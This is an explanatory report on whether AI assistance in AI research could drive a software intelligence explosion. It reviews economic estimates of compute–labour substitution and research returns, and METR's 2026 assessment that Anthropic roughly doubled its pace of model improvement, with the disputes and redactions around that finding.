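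### Two answers from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, they must be able to substitute one for the other, but if they hardly changed the mix, they probably need both in fixed proportions.

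Their first model measures research compute as a count of operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. The second measures it by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

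A made-up example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose operations become ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's staff grows tenfold and its research compute and largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee has grown 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, which implies an elasticity of 2. But an experiment at the new frontier takes 1,000 times as many operations, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can run only as many frontier experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. A 100-fold rise in relative price has therefore led to a tenfold fall in use per employee, which implies an elasticity of 0.5.

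The choice between the models depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size. If plain operations were the right measure, as the first model assumes, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate. The estimate changed completely, which counts against the first model.

The second model also has a serious weakness. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction hardly matters, but holding it constant means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. The model therefore can't account for any real shift in that number, and its near-zero estimate mostly reflects changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

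There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Most of the robustness checks gave similar answers, but when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first model's elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, although if *a* is 0.5 the ceiling would be about 270, too high to matter for a long time.

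Better evidence would probably have to come from inside the companies. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues this, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Automated researchers might also learn more from each experiment. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could look for more such regularities, catch mistakes before a run starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompting and other methods that need little training.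 Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for experiments on models of a given ability. But as Whitfill and Wu note, this doesn't allow more experiments at the frontier if the same algorithms make the frontier model correspondingly more capable.

### Returns to software research

Even without a shortage of chips, ideas may run out faster than AI can add researchers. Forethought measures this with a single number, r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose that all the researchers are AIs running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

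2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 0.7, this is 1.35. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first year before progress slows. With r at 3, the factor is 0.63, and the doublings take 19 days, then 12, then 7.6. Taken literally, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in under three months, though physical limits would intervene at some point.

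Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This rising difficulty makes an explosion less likely, but rules one out only if the difficulty rises fast enough.

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of r. For image recognition, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard logic problem. For algorithms in general, efficiency rose about 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates rose about 7 percent, so r is roughly 4. After allowing for new capabilities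 and for gains that multiply together, Forethought's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. These last adjustments are judgements, and the final range does not settle the question.

Training time is a further obstacle, because a new model may need months of training before it can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless each generation takes less time than the last, however large the improvements become. Forethought thinks developers could achieve this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to make the model better.

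### Crediting research with the work of bigger computers

These estimates of r come from years in which training compute was growing quickly. If the benefit of the transformer grew from 6-fold to thousands-fold because developers bought more chips, then a calculation that credits the whole gain to researchers makes research look far too productive. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration, in which an AI system's capability is

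C = min(A, T) × T.

T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and C is capability. While A is less than T, C rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, C stays at T², and better algorithms don't raise it unless training compute also increases.

Anson Ho made this point in Epoch AI's essay on software progress and also noted an error in the opposite direction. Earlier work had assumed that software improves 3-fold a year, but his best guess is 10-fold. If research input is unchanged, the higher rate roughly doubles r, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. On balance, Ho thought an explosion less likely than he had before. He still gave about a 15 percent chance of something like a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, because automated researchers might find many improvements that work at a fixed scale, or make better training data.

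Davidson's reply, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), accepts that the bias exists but argues that it is small if developers measure their progress often. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. But on fixed chips, it would have had to train the second model with 10²⁵ FLOP as well. If the old algorithms could match that smaller model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain that matters for a software intelligence explosion is 2.5.

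The measured gap between transformers and LSTMs supports his argument about frequency. At the slopes Gundlach and colleagues found, the transformer's advantage grows about 17 percent in the three months it takes compute to grow 1.5-fold, but about 1,300-fold as compute grows from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP. A company that compares each quarter's methods with the previous quarter's will therefore only slightly overstate an improvement, even one that depends heavily on scale.

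However, Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and the published estimates of r mostly use trends over many years. Even a modest correction can matter when r is close to 1. In his example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would lower r from 1.2 to 0.9. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle this.

Forethought raised another problem in 2025, which measuring more often doesn't solve. Each increase in compute may let researchers discover methods that nobody could usefully have tried before. If compute were fixed, they would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that researchers have looked for methods that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them, and would look for other methods if compute stopped growing. That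 seems plausible, but the easy improvements at a fixed scale might still run out.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations in one calculation. They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research input have both grown about 3-fold a year. At this value, progress slows unless each doubling of software efficiency also doubles effective research. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise effective research by about 15 percent to keep progress from slowing.

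To see how close developers are to this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit at the start of that period. Later, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. If that is true, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1,

or about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A researcher's own productivity also isn't the same as the output of research, which depends on compute too. So the loop was probably below the threshold over this period.

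The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, though. If software progress were 10-fold a year and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research input has probably been growing faster than 3-fold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

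The result also describes research as a whole, and any of several inputs could later weaken the loop. The inputs Cunningham and colleagues list are human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training, and running the AI researchers. Higher revenue could pay for more data and chips, which would strengthen the loop, but more slowly than software improvements alone would. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may accelerate mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and optimising code, while its broader abilities improve at a more ordinary pace.

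The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic, estimating in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks, which show that its models succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed only 22 percent of the time if nobody corrected the errors. On METR's benchmark, Naam estimates that a recent model could complete tasks that take a person about four hours with 80 percent reliability. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough measure, but it is a good reason not to judge automated research by benchmarks.

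Much of the difference between Naam's estimate and the other calculation depends on how much AI helps researchers. If AI makes them four times as productive, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. In a METR survey, technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. With those gains, the same formula would make the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which is close to Naam's range. Self-reports are weak evidence for either conclusion.

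Running more agents may not make up the difference. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that adding parallel agents solves many problems faster but soon stops improving results on hard ones. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly expects more repetition and waste as developers add agents and compute. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, these diminishing returns correspond to a low value of λ. If λ is 0.5, for example, 100 times as much effective research produces only 10 times as much progress.

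All these estimates describe the loop up to about the middle of 2026, and it seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point of capability to add more to research than the last, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (discussed in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*). This is consistent with a strengthening loop, though critics point out that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster.

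## Anthropic, 2025 to 2026: faster progress with AI assistance

Until mid-2026, estimates of the feedback loop relied on public figures because the companies kept most of their data private. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, probably mostly because its staff used AI in their research. This is the best evidence so far that AI assistance speeds up AI progress, but outsiders can't see most of the material behind it, and part of the acceleration may have another cause.

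### What METR saw

A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

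Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data on his blog, thezvi. The data include benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for training in each area, and past estimates of the efficiency of Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, line-of-code counts, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

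METR considers a marked acceleration surprising in principle. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growing compute, so a company would probably need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to move much faster. Still, most of the staff on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, though they continued to disagree about the evidence.

### What a point on the index means

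METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines scores on benchmarks of different difficulty into one measure of capability, using the approach of Ho and colleagues. Anthropic's version also covers models the company hasn't released.

On such a scale, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly the same number of points at any starting level, so steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. If the line becomes twice as steep, the yearly growth factor is squared, so effective compute that used to grow tenfold a year would now grow a hundredfold.

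The scale gets less reliable as models approach full marks. On a benchmark where the slope α in Ho and colleagues' formula is 1, the first unit of capability above the benchmark's difficulty raises a model's score from 50 to 73 percent, but the fifth raises it only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. A few wrongly marked questions could hide such a small change or create the appearance of one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

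### How much faster, and how much of it is AI

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The confidence interval covers the noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which would exaggerate the later change, or because other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR settled on a rough doubling but would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

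METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, rather than by the full 1.9.

| Analysis | Pace relative to before October 2025 | Multiplier due to AI, if AI explains 80 percent of the increase |
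|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Highest result | 2.9 | 2.1 |

METR made its guess about the overall doubling, so applying 80 percent to the other rows is only illustrative. It thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life".

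### What the compute figures rule out

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic showed METR the figures for each area of training, which the public version leaves out. If training compute grows fivefold every year, it adds the same number of points every year, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

Compute may still have mattered a good deal. METR's fitted line rises by about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the earlier rate was about 15. As a hypothetical example, if growth in training compute supplied 7 of those 15 points and still supplies 7, the contribution from better methods and data has almost tripled, from 8 points a year to 22. Even then, the present pace would fall by about a quarter if training compute stopped growing, and by more if some of the new methods work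 only at larger scale.

METR's finding also concerns training compute only. Anthropic's spending on research and development compute rose steeply in 2026, so its experiments probably had much more compute too, and some of the acceleration could come from running more of them. AI assistants also run on chips, so progress credited to them is partly due to a new use of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day in October 2026. That would be about $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI calculated it at list prices, and running the agents presumably costs the company less.

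METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding on chips is not very surprising, since Anthropic buys much of its capacity far in advance. The finding on data is more informative because it counts against the view that a shortage of text or practice problems will soon stall progress. More of a resource can still help even when its supply isn't preventing progress, and Anthropic might well move faster with twice as many chips.

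### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures are far above the estimated doubling of progress.

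The answers may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

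But a twelvefold gain could be real and still only double the pace. By Amdahl's law, if 55 percent of the work goes 12 times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

times as fast. A researcher might finish an analysis script in five minutes instead of an hour, then spend as long as before deciding what to test and waiting for the result. If she thinks mainly of the script when she answers the poll, she will report a twelvefold gain.

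AI also makes it worthwhile to do tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. Someone who can make 12 graphs in the time that one used to take produces less than 12 times the value, because she would have made the most useful graph first. Across the company, a shortage of experiments limits how much extra research effort can add. In the substitution formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 12 times the effort yields only 1.8 times the research.

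Another reason is that a model finishing training in October contains ideas from earlier months, when the assistants were worse. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between the arrival of a new model and its effect on progress. If this explains much of the gap, progress should speed up further as the newer assistants' contributions reach finished models. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, but it doesn't attribute them to this delay in particular.

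### The companies' own measures

Anthropic had already published an index of automated research in September 2026. In it, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research may be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

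Such an index is hard to convert into a rate of progress. If the 26 percent measured working time and Claude did that part instantly, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35. The remaining gain would have to come from assistance with the other 74 percent. This is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, which was that they thought assistance mattered more than autonomous work. The share could also rise quickly for a while without the pace changing as much, as long as people had to do the slowest parts.

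Anthropic's own estimate of its speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure of 1.9 is higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

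In its August risk report, Anthropic had written that AI assistance had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

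The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

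OpenAI publishes more about individual tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Such an increase can make an agent much more useful. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. With a success rate of 23 percent, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, per task, so the agent saves almost no time. With 46 percent, the average is 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast as without the agent.

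The gain depends heavily on the task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent that involved launching runs and 25 percent that involved writing code to run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the agents also struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that OpenAI's figures for research activity don't by themselves show faster scientific progress.

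OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The researchers value the agents highly, and they seem to value a given percentage of compute somewhat more than the same percentage of headcount. These trades are hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up either.

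In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the new records to update his comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks. Extrapolating from capability scores suggests that a leading model of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. His estimate from Google's data is about 9 minutes. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, so the ratio is a poor measure of ability. Still, a doubled rate of progress on AECI needn't mean that Anthropic's models are becoming useful for everything twice as fast.

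### Was Anthropic catching up?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024 and took up METR's result in November 2026, offers the most serious alternative explanation, which is that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled its pace in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, but almost all of that acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend line didn't change until late 2025, when it became about twice as steep. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, which were not good enough then.

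If so, METR compared Anthropic's present pace with an unusually slow period. METR lists this as one way it might be overestimating the acceleration, and accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. For the figure to reach 80 percent a year later, though, AI's contribution must have grown while the earlier boost faded or became a small part of a larger total. That is possible, since the easy gains from a new training method run out. But on a graph it looks much the same as a single change in late 2025 whose effect continued.

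Future data should help distinguish the two explanations. If reasoning training caused the change, the line should stay straight or flatten as the easy gains run out. If AI assistance is now the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, unless another input becomes scarce.

dprkay suggests that the line may also combine two different events. Claude Mythos was the first of a new family of models, larger than the Opus models before it. A one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits METR's graph quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, and a steeper slope after it still leaves a substantial acceleration. But with so few models, the choice of which ones to put on the line makes a noticeable difference.

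The evidence above concerns only Anthropic, and we don't know whether AI assistance speeds up other companies as much. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026, which suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company making faster progress. Loss on unseen code is harder to tune for than a benchmark, and OpenAI has proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. But the faster fall in loss may reflect two years of postponed pretraining work, and METR has not had comparable access to OpenAI's records of research progress.

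### The missing evidence

The evidence that Anthropic redacted could probably settle much of this dispute. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. With the estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, outsiders could check whether gains in late 2025 came mainly from reinforcement learning and whether other gains had replaced them by October 2026.

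The full data might not settle everything. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for training methods but less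 convincing for summary figures, such as the yearly gain in efficiency, which would help outsiders without revealing to competitors how to achieve it.

### Judgement and tasks that are hard to check

On 20 November METR published new tests of public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier benchmark, on which the length of tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every four months. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

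In one test, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended work.

These results suggest a limit on how much the present kind of assistant can speed up work at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and AECI mostly measures such tasks. Choosing a research direction is harder to practise, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If an assistant can't choose a direction, people have to do it, and they also have to evaluate a growing number of results. But Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, and Anthropic's staff were already using a more capable one.
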